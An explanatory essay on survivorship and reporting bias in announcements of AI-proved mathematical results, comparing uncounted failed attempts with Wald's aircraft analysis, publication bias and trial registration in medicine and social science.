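# Survivorship bias in claims about AI research: how failed attempts are reported in mathematics and other sciences

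## The objection that failures go uncounted

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some filter while ignoring those that did not. For example, someone who studies the profits of only the companies still in business will overestimate what companies earn, because the bankrupt ones are missing. Critics see the same error in claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) achieves in research. Developers and users announce the problems their systems solve but rarely mention the failures, so outsiders cannot work out how often the systems succeed.

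AI systems can now prove important theorems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder 2026) ranked unsolved problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-studied, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among them was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems a month earlier. But outsiders seldom learn how many problems a company tried. A system that proved a hundred results after trying 120 problems would be far more reliable than one that tried 40,000 to get the same number, though the proofs would be equally valid.

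### Problems, prompts, agents and proofs

An open problem is a question that mathematicians have stated and nobody has answered. Much of the public evidence about AI concerns the Erdős problems, many hundreds of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom tracks them on a website, and they range from famous conjectures to questions that hardly anyone had looked at in decades.

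The simplest way to use an AI system on such a problem is to give it a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. Physics World reported that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro the bare statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 60 years, and got back a solution. An AI agent is a model set up to use tools, so it can run programs, read the output and try again without a person at each step. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave their agents a command line, mathematical software and an offline library of papers. Each agent worked on one problem until it had an answer or reached a limit of $300 or 72 hours. One run of this sort is an attempt, whether it ends in success, in giving up or at a spending limit. A person's try at the same problem is also an attempt.

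Their 68 problems form a benchmark, a set of tasks with a common scoring rule for comparing systems. It is also a fixed-list test, because Bloom chose the problems beforehand and the two researchers reported the outcome for all of them. The best of five systems solved 3 percent. An answer counted only if it was a formal proof, one written so that a program (here Lean, a widely used proof checker) can verify every step. A second program checked that the agent had proved the exact statement it was given, without adding assumptions.

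A formal proof lets readers check that a result is correct without trusting its author, but it contains no information about the other problems on which the same system made no progress.

### Tao's statement of the objection

Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this objection in a January post on Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians. Tao argued that people and company research groups have little incentive to report that an AI tool made no real progress on an open problem, and that such reports are less likely to go viral than reports of success. The news people hear is therefore "inevitably highly skewed towards the positive results". Even if users reported every failure, most readers would be left with the same picture if nobody shared those reports.

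Tao recommended a project in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven logged failures alongside successes. Based on it, he put the success rate of that winter's models on the Erdős problems at about one or two percent. He added that with more than 600 of the problems open, even that rate produces an impressive number of solutions, mostly to the easier problems.

Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an August essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, gives the fuller version of the objection. Tao starts from a deliberately vague prediction: some AI tools will soon, at some expense and with some human supervision, manage some research-level tasks with some rate of success. Two people who disagree about whether AI can do mathematics may just be interpreting each "some" differently. An announced proof specifies the task, but usually not the success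 rate or the expense.

Tao wrote that most of the public evidence suffers from severe reporting bias because "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom, who built their benchmark partly in response, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The denominator is the total number of problems or attempts.

Tao had other complaints about the same evidence that are easily confused with this one. The closest concerns cost. Binder tried to estimate the computing power behind the recent proofs, but found that the companies do not release the relevant information and release proxies for it only inconsistently. For nine problems, he estimated an average cost of about $110 per solution, excluding outliers such as the work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, at about $2.7 million. These figures cover only successes. If a system spent $110 on every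 problem and solved one in fifty, each solution would cost $5,500 once the failures were included.

Undisclosed human help is a separate problem from uncounted failures, since a company could publish every failure and still not disclose how much people helped. Price's case is unusually clear because the prompt was bare. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect that mathematically sophisticated users were behind most of the prominent announcements, and nobody can tell how much human insight guided the search without seeing the prompts and conversations.

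Another problem is overlap with existing literature, which Tao calls contamination. In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten Erdős problems whose answers were already in print. Binder recalls that the problems were so obscure that few people had realized this. Over the following months AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems classified as solved, and Scientific American described most of that help as "a kind of souped-up literature search". Adamczewski and Bloom concede that the boundary is blurry between reproducing a published proof from training data and recombining known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. They avoid the first case by using only problems with no complete solution in the literature. They also complain that nobody had systematically run different models on the same problems, so announcements could not show which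 model was better.

The choice of problems is another source of selection. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that early in 2026 Tao noticed that the less a person had contributed, the simpler the solution tended to be, which he attributed partly to selection. Unattended AI scales well, so users can try it on large numbers of neglected problems, many of which have easy solutions. This had changed by December, when Binder found that AI was solving problems near the top of his ranking and far down it at roughly similar rates. Bloom, who had criticized the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, now considers a few of the AI solutions a watershed, including the one to the famous unit distance conjecture.

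### Wald's aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American bombers return from missions with most of their bullet holes in the fuselage, and the military wants to put armor there. The statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armor the engines instead, because the planes hit in the engines did not come back.

Wald did work on the problem as a member of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, but Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found "very little evidence for the best bits". Casselman relies on Wald's own memoranda and on the guide to them that Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego published in 1984. The memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about where to put armor. The group's general policy seems to have been to answer the question asked and leave military decisions to the military.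 *That Survivorship Bias Plane* traces the famous picture of an aircraft covered in red dots to recent drawings made for the internet, not to Wald. The story does have one witness, W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, who later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald had worked from the opposite premise.

Wald devised a way to estimate the damage on planes that nobody could inspect. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980) reprints the wartime memoranda that describe it. In one example, with invented numbers, 400 planes set out and 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The estimate depends on the assumptions that enemy fire accounts for all the losses and that a plane has the same chance, q, of surviving each hit, however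 many it has already taken.

Now imagine that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark a plane without harming it. Of the planes that would have collected exactly two marks, real bullets let only a fraction q × q get home. The 29 that did get home with two holes therefore stand for 29/q² planes in the imaginary battle, and the same reasoning applies to the other groups. Together they must add up to the 160 planes that did not come through untouched:

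68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is a q of about 0.85, so a single hit brings down a plane about 15 percent of the time.

Wald looked for the weak spots by comparing where hits should fall with where they appeared on returning planes. In his example, the engines make up 27 percent of the exposed area and should take about the same share of hits, but they have only 19 percent of the holes. Dividing their share of the holes by their share of the area and multiplying by 0.85 gives 0.61, the chance of surviving a hit to the engines.

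| Part | Share of exposed area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 0.39 |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 0.05 |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 0.15 |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 0.02 |

The popular story leaves out how much Wald had to know about the missing planes. The first equation works only because he knew that 400 had taken off. Without that number, the 160 is unknown too, and q can't be calculated from the bullet holes. He could still have ranked the parts from most to least vulnerable using only the holes, the areas, and the assumption that hits land in proportion to area, for which Wallis said he had good evidence.

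A reader of AI announcements usually has less information than Wald did. The announced proofs correspond to the planes that returned, but an air force knows how many planes it sent out, while the reader usually doesn't know how many proofs were attempted. Even ranking fields by how well AI does in them is difficult. To conclude that AI is better at combinatorics than at geometry because more combinatorics proofs have appeared, the reader would need to know how the attempts were divided between the two fields, which corresponds to the areas in Wald's analysis.

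### Publication bias and the file drawer

Survivorship bias is a mistake in reasoning that can arise from any filter, from enemy fire to bankruptcy. Publication bias is one such filter, because positive or striking results are published more often than others. A reader who treats the published studies as all the research commits survivorship bias. The statistician Theodore Sterling first discussed publication bias in 1959, according to the encyclopedia article *Publication bias*. Finished studies that nobody published, usually because they found nothing, are called the file drawer. The term is associated with a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, "The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results". Critiques of machine learning still cite that paper, including *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024). The "tolerance" in Rosenthal's title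 is the number of unseen studies with no effect that would have to exist before a published finding stopped being statistically significant.

Tao's term, reporting bias, is broader than publication bias. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) uses it to cover both publication bias and outcome reporting bias, in which researchers publish a study but select or change what they report to make the results look positive.

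*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failed attempts unpublished, in the "file drawer", made sense as long as finding someone else's failure took more work than repeating it. It argues that finding the failure now takes less work, because language models can search and digest failures in bulk.

Unreported AI failures in mathematics differ somewhat from the unpublished null results of the file drawer problem. A null result comes from a completed study that found no effect, and it is evidence about the world. If patients on a drug do no better than patients on a placebo, doctors have learned something about the drug. A failed attempt to prove a theorem leaves the question as open as before. It is evidence about the solver and weaker evidence about how hard the problem is.

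### What the missing attempts could change

How much the missing attempts matter depends on the kind of claim. An existence claim is that a system has produced a particular result, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A rate claim is about how often a system succeeds on problems of a stated kind. A comparison claim is that one system does better than another system, its predecessor or people.

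The problem rate, which is the share of problems on a list that were solved at least once, can differ widely from the attempt rate, which is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at each of 100 problems and solves five of the problems, once each. Its problem rate is 5 percent and its attempt rate is 0.5 percent, and a press release could truthfully report either.

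Outsiders can sometimes partly answer the objection without help from the companies. Binder's ranking is a list of problems that the AI developers did not choose, and AI systems together have solved 32 of its top 100. They cannot have tried more than 100 of these, so they have solved at least 32 percent of the ones they tried. This gives a lower bound on the problem rate, but the attempt rate, the cost and the record of any single system remain unknown.

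The objection raises three questions. The first is which claims hidden failures damage. An existence claim backed by a formal proof looks far less exposed to them than a claim about how often attempts succeed. The second is whether people and machines are in the same position. Mathematicians do not usually publish lists of the theorems they failed to prove, and scientists were leaving unsuccessful studies unpublished long before language models existed. The third is what disclosure would help. Other sciences have tried registration, a public, dated record of a study made before anyone knows its outcome, and the Registered Report, a paper that a journal accepts based on its question and method before the results exist. An AI developer could in principle do something similar with a list of open problems.

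## What unreported failures change and what they leave standing

Unreported failures can make a published result less likely to be true, but only if the method for checking results sometimes lets wrong ones through. Much of empirical science relies on such a method. For example, researchers compare patients on a drug with patients on a placebo and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they saw. By convention, if that would happen less than 5 percent of the time, the result is statistically significant and counts as a finding.

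### Findings that rest on a statistical test

Suppose twenty teams each test a drug that does nothing, and each has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding no effect. The chance that all twenty do so is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one team wrongly finds an effect is about 64 percent. If only teams that find an effect publish, readers see only positive studies of a useless drug, whereas if all twenty publish, they see about one success in twenty, as chance predicts.

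Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of a field's positive findings that are true:

share true = R(1 − β) / (R(1 − β) + α)

R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those the field tests, so R = 0.1 means one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. β is the chance that a study misses a real effect, and 1 − β, the chance of detecting it, is the study's power. α is the chance that a study finds an effect where there is none, usually 5 percent.

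If a field with R = 0.1 and a power of 0.8 tests 1,100 hypotheses, 100 of them are true, and its studies detect 80 of those. The studies also report positive results for 5 percent of the 1,000 false hypotheses, which adds 50 false findings. Of the 130 positive findings, 80 are true, or about 62 percent.

The 970 null results don't appear in the formula, and publishing them wouldn't change how many of the 130 findings are true. But without them, a reader can't easily estimate R or tell whether other teams have already tested the same hypothesis and found nothing. Ioannidis derived a second formula for hypotheses tested by several teams. If ten teams test each hypothesis and readers hear only of the positive results, almost all of the 100 true effects produce at least one positive study, but so do about 400 of the 1,000 false ones. The share of claimed effects that are real drops from 62 percent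 to 20 percent. Full publication would largely solve this, because a real effect would show up in about eight of the ten studies and a false one usually in none or one.

Researchers can also hide failures inside a single study by trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Ioannidis represents this with u, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers present as findings. In the same field with one team per hypothesis, a u of 10 percent cuts the share of findings that are true from 62 to about 36 percent.

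In a reply to Ioannidis, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called his proof that most published findings are false partly circular. They objected that his model treats studies as such weak evidence that even a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, can't provide more than modest support for an effect. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that other critics found his assumptions too pessimistic. These objections are about how many findings are false and don't affect the arithmetic of the twenty teams.

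Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the formula is simpler in terms of odds: the odds that a finding is true are R × (1 − β)/α. In the example this is 0.1 × 16, or 1.6 true findings for every false one, which again gives a probability of 62 percent. If a second, independent study also finds the effect, the odds are multiplied by 16 again, and the probability rises to about 96 percent. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, recommended replication for this reason. The calculation assumes that the second team would have published its result even if it hadn't found the effect. Moonesinghe and colleagues also cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently.

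### Proofs that a program has checked

For a formal proof, the equivalent of α is the chance that the proof checker accepts a wrong proof, which is zero if the checker is sound. As α approaches zero, (1 − β)/α grows without limit, and the share of accepted proofs that are correct approaches 100 percent however small R is. A proof that passes after a million failed attempts is as good as one that passes on the first try. Hidden failures therefore can't undermine the existence claim that a system has proved a particular formal statement.

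Real proof checkers are software and can have bugs. In Lean, a component called the kernel does the final check, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make it accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean (2026). That bug did not affect Comparator, the checking program that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs and that Adamczewski and Bloom used for their benchmark. The second bug did affect Comparator, according to the next release notes for Lean.

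A false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, revealed the second bug. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in a postmortem excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug there. The current version had already fixed that bug.

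While a checker has such a bug, the number of attempts matters again, because a system that makes thousands of attempts has more chances to trigger it. But anyone can easily recheck a suspicious proof by running the same file through the repaired kernel or a second checker, whereas rechecking a doubtful drug trial usually requires new patients.

### Proofs that a fallible grader has checked

Many AI proofs fall between the drug trial and the formal proof because they are written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a person or another language model judges them.

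Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 different problems and produces 20 correct proofs. A grader accepts all 20 but also accepts 1 percent of the 980 wrong ones, or about 10. About a third of the 30 accepted proofs are then false, even though the grader rejects 99 percent of wrong proofs. If the 30 accepted proofs had come from only 50 attempts, probably none would be false, because the grader would accept an average of only 0.2 of the roughly 20 wrong proofs. A reader who sees only the 30 accepted proofs can't tell these cases apart, so here the number of unreported failures affects how likely a given proof is to be correct.

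More attempts don't fix this. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests, then tested the passing programs more thoroughly. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed, and some could not match a single try by a stronger model even with unlimited tries. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of tries was often below ten, because right and wrong answers both accumulate with more tries, and on hard problems the wrong ones accumulate faster. If only one of the 1,000 answers in the example were correct, about ten wrong ones would pass with it.

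Adding another grader helps in the same way as running a second drug trial. If the new grader also passed 1 percent of wrong proofs, and its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, only about one accepted proof in 200 would be false. Two copies of the same language model are unlikely to make such independent mistakes. Agents can also pass errors to each other. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents work on a problem over several rounds and share notes. The paper warns that if the model acting as verifier accepts a false lemma, later agents may repeat it with growing confidence.

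Real graders can be much worse than the one in the example. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of a Google DeepMind agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The agent's verifier, a language model, marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. If the verifier was right to reject the other 488, it passed about 22 percent of the wrong answers. The mathematicians caught these errors before publication, but someone who trusted the verifier would have announced more than twice as many wrong solutions as right ones.

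### What a proof checker does not settle

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same thing as the original problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. The formal version must specify that the set is not empty; otherwise it is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. Another plausible-looking version reverses the order of "there is a point" and "for every point". It means only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Lean would accept a correct proof of that version, but that proof would not establish the theorem.

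*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, calls an unfaithful statement a misformalization. Contributors have fixed 291 of them. The paper distinguishes three levels of error:

- The original problem was clear, but the person or program translating it into Lean got it wrong.
- The original left something out that mathematicians take for granted, such as the exclusion of trivial cases.
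- The written source did not say what its author meant.

An AI system that tries every statement in such a collection will tend to find the flawed ones, because a mistake in a statement can make a hard problem easy. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 statements are trivially provable by accident, and that the system proves all of these and 2 percent of the rest. About half of its roughly 40 valid proofs then don't answer the intended question. Reviewers of the actual collection mainly find misformalizations when they inspect what automated provers have proved or disproved. Feng and colleagues had the same trouble with proofs in prose, where 50 of the 63 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.

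The best protection is a statement that experts wrote and reviewed before anyone had a proof. The collection already included a formal statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question about polynomial maps, when news of a counterexample appeared. A formal proof could therefore confirm the counterexample against wording that its discoverer had not chosen. For Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, Bloom reviewed the statements that a program had translated into Lean.

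A checker also can't determine whether a result is new. For eight of the 13 answers that Feng and colleagues accepted as solving the intended problem, the literature already contained a solution. One was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't realize they had solved an Erdős problem. The mathematicians found searching for earlier solutions harder than checking the proofs, and as the search continued, the number of solutions they believed to be new fell from nine to five.

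### How often a system succeeds

A proof checker can verify that a system's proofs are correct, but not how often its attempts succeed. If a company announces ten formally proved theorems, its system may have tried 20 problems and solved 50 percent of them, or tried 500 and solved 2 percent. Lean would accept the same ten proofs in both cases, so they show only that the success rate is above zero.

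A success rate requires a clear definition of success as well as a count of attempts. Feng and colleagues' 700 problems could yield a rate of 9 percent if success means a technically correct answer, 1.9 percent if the answer must address the intended problem, or 0.7 percent if it must also seem new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions that the system only found in the literature. The denominator is also uncertain, because a website listed the 700 problems as open but nobody had confirmed that each one was.

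Whether an attempt failed can also be uncertain. Zámečník and colleagues ran their system on about 3,800 open problems from research papers and estimate that it solved 214. They did not systematically review the answers that the system hadn't flagged as promising, so some of the apparent failures may be unnoticed successes.

### Repeated tries

A success rate also depends on how many tries the system gets at each problem. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, one try fails with probability 1 − p and m tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of at least one success is therefore

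1 − (1 − p)^m

This is the same calculation as for the twenty drug trials, except that the successes are now real. If each try has a 2 percent chance of solving the problem, ten tries give an 18 percent chance of at least one success and 100 tries give 87 percent. A developer who reports only that the system solved the problem doesn't tell readers whether it nearly always succeeds or needed dozens of tries.

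The average success rate over a whole list of problems can serve as p in the formula only if all the problems are equally hard for the system. The table shows three imaginary lists of 100 problems, each with an average success rate of 2 percent per try.

| List of 100 problems | Expected number solved with 1 try each | With 10 tries each | With 100 tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem has a 2% chance per try | 2 | 18 | 87 |
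| 10 problems have a 20% chance, 90 have none | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 problems are certain, 98 have no chance | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When problems vary in difficulty and each gets more than one try, using the average success rate in the formula overestimates the number solved. Extra tries add nothing once an easy problem is solved, and they rarely help with a nearly impossible one. The correct method is to apply the formula to each problem separately and then average the results.

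Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, observed this on 128 mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially with the number of tries. Progress across the whole set was much slower, because a few problems with tiny chances of success made up a growing share of those still unsolved. They showed that if there are enough such problems, the unsolved share eventually shrinks only as a power of the number of tries, m, roughly in proportion to m^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law. The exponent b depends on how chances of success are distributed among the hardest problems. If b is one half, each halving of the unsolved share requires quadrupling the total number of tries. If every problem had a 2 percent chance per try, each halving would require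 only about 34 more tries.

Open problems seem to vary widely in how often a model can solve them. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main test and some extra runs, GPT-6 Astra solved one Erdős problem in all six tries but failed in all 172 of its tries at 56 others.

### Whether one system is better than another

Comparison claims have the same difficulties as rate claims, and the problems may also change between the two measurements. Suppose a system solves 20 percent of neglected problems and 1 percent of famous ones. In spring its developers try it on 100 neglected problems and 900 famous ones, and it solves 29. In autumn they try the same system on 900 neglected problems and 100 famous ones, and it solves 181. The success rate has risen from about 3 percent to 18 percent without any improvement in the system. A better system can also look worse. If a new system were twice as good on both kinds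 of problem but its developers used it only on famous ones, it would solve 2 percent, compared with its predecessor's 3 percent in spring.

Differences between real problem lists can be larger than this. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. GPT-5.5 resolved 26 percent of them with a limit of $50 per conjecture, but none of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 with a limit of $300.

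Someone could easily mistake such a difference for progress when comparing results across the four sets of papers that Zámečník and colleagues used. With GPT-5.6 Sol, their system solved an estimated 4 percent of problems from past editions of STOC and two other theoretical computer science conferences, and an estimated 9 percent of those associated with a combinatorics workshop. With the older GPT-5.5, it solved 4 of 420 problems, about 1 percent, from the 2026 edition of STOC. The gap between 1 and 9 percent is not a reliable measure of improvement between the models, because the problems and the counting methods differed. For STOC 2026, the researchers counted only the four solutions that the papers' authors had confirmed, while the other figures are estimates. The older model also had four rounds per problem, while the newer one had two.

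Two systems that try the same problems can be compared even if nobody discloses how many problems there were. If one solves 30 and the other 10, the first has three times the success rate on that list, whether it contains 50 problems or 5,000. *OEIS Open* could make this kind of comparison because AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, had already attempted the same 492 conjectures. AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9 percent of them, and GPT-5.5 resolved 26 percent at a similar cost.

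How a shared list of problems was chosen still matters. *h1* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving system of the same name, compares it with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problem statements from a figure in the AlphaProof Nexus paper. AlphaProof Nexus had solved all six, after trying 353 statements. Such a list favors AlphaProof Nexus because it leaves out any problem that *h1* might have solved and AlphaProof Nexus had not. For its chart of cost against success, *h1* uses only the five statements that all three systems in the comparison had solved at least once. The sixth is excluded because every *h1* attempt at it ran out of time in Lean, which favors *h1*. The paper discloses both choices and reports success rates for all six statements, so readers can see how the selection affects the result.

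## Null results in medicine, psychology, physics and chemistry

To measure how many studies go unpublished, researchers need a list of studies made before the results were known. Wald's equivalent was the count of 400 planes that took off. Without such a list, researchers must infer the missing studies from the published ones. For example, if small studies of a treatment report larger effects than big ones, other small studies with unimpressive results may be unpublished. But the effects could also differ because the small studies enrolled different patients. The best evidence comes from funders and regulators, who know which studies took place even if the results were never published.

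### Survey experiments with a known funder

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) is a US program that runs researchers' survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. It sends proposals out for peer review, has accepted fewer than a quarter of them in some periods, and requires samples large enough to detect an effect.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, started with all 249 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for the resulting papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found none. After dropping book chapters and cases they could not resolve, they had 221 experiments. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if the data supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

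| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 (4%) | 31 (34%) | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 (12%) | 32 (39%) | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 (65%) | 7 (15%) | 10 (21%) |

Strong results were published about three times as often as null results, and most of the difference arose before submission. Researchers wrote up only 17 of the 48 null results. Of those 17, 10 (59 percent) were published, compared with 64 percent of the strong results that researchers wrote up.

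Twenty-six authors explained in detail why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had given other projects priority. The remaining two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, based on smaller and less representative samples.

Editors may still share the blame, because authors who expect a rejection don't submit. The 17 null results that authors wrote up may also have been the most publishable ones, in which case the similar acceptance rates are weak evidence of how editors would treat the rest. And some of the experiments that were never written up may have been bad ones. TESS's rules make a small sample an unlikely cause of a null result, but respondents may not have noticed the change in wording that was supposed to affect them.

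Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in a draft titled *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and January 2018. In the draft, authors had left 28 percent of null results unwritten, down from 65 percent, and had published 46 percent, up from 21 percent. Journals accepted submitted papers with null and significant results at almost the same rate. The final version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), also concludes that authors are much less likely than before to abandon insignificant results.

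Part of this improvement may come from a change in definitions. Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the result for the main hypothesis was statistically significant, so they had no mixed category. If all the mixed results in the earlier study had counted as null, its share of unwritten null results would have been 32 percent, close to the new figure. That is the extreme case, since some of the mixed experiments presumably supported their main hypothesis.

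How often null results go unreported also differs between subjects. *Characterizing the File Drawer* searched trial registries, funders' records and research labs for unreported studies of programs for parents. It found that researchers write up most of their statistically insignificant results about children's test scores.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. The company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, along with how it will analyze the data. Afterward it must submit the results, including the raw data. The FDA's files therefore include unsuccessful trials.

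Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files with the medical journals. The comparison covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in articles that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and three appeared as the FDA had judged them. In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials, or 94 percent, therefore looked positive, while the FDA had judged 38 of all 74, or 51 percent, positive.

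In each of the trials behind the 11 misleading articles, the drug had not done significantly better than placebo on the primary outcome, the measure the company had named in advance as the main test of the drug. Nine of the articles left this result out, and two gave more prominence to a more favorable result.

The researchers also calculated an effect size, the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so selective publication had inflated the apparent benefit by about a third. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs* (2018) combined 522 published and unpublished trials, and all 21 drugs still did better than placebo, mostly by a modest amount. This is far from the worst case that Rosenthal imagined in 1979, in which every published finding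 is a fluke (recounted in Sparks, *Prying Open the File Drawer*, 2009).

The 2008 study could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Trial size doesn't explain the pattern, because the published and unpublished trials were about equally large.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the original analysis with 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47 percent) were openly published as unsuccessful, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs (four of 37 trials in the update's count, three of 36 in the original paper's). The effect size was inflated by 0.05 for the newer drugs, half the 0.10 for the older ones.

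Two of the newer trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, show how a company can publish a failure and still hide it. Neither trial produced a statistically significant result. The only article about them pooled their data and used a different method of accounting for patients who had dropped out, which together gave a significant result. It reported each trial's own result on the fifth page of the results section.

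New rules on trial registration probably contributed to the improvement. But Turner and colleagues note that antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials, which might have changed their behavior even without the rules. The newer trials were about three times as large, and a large trial is harder to leave unpublished. With only four drugs, a few companies' habits make a big difference to the results. Five of the six unpublished trials concerned one drug, vilazodone, while the makers of the two newest drugs published all their trials.

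### How trial registration works

Registration gives everyone a list like the one in the FDA's files. In the United States it works as follows:

1. The sponsor, meaning the company, university or agency responsible for a trial, creates an entry on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. The entry describes the trial's purpose and design, who may take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes. Leading journals want this done before the first patient enrolls, while the law allows a further 21 days.
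2. The sponsor may change the entry later, but the website keeps the dated earlier versions, so readers can see what changed and when.
3. Within a year of the trial's completion, the sponsor submits the results for those outcomes and any adverse events, whatever they show. Some sponsors can get extensions.
4. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the website, checks the submission and posts it. No journal editor has to find it interesting.

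The website opened in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it until journals put pressure on them. In 2004 an international committee of medical editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73 percent over five months in 2005. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 added a legal duty to report results for most trials of drugs and medical devices with a connection to the United States, according to *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, by the law firm McDermott, lists the exemptions, which include phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford, the law has effectively applied only to trials due to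 report after January 2018.

### Missing results and switched outcomes

Many sponsors still don't comply. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the website. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. The 29.6 percent figure doesn't measure how often companies do this, because outsiders don't know what the missing results are, and some of the late trials had public funding.

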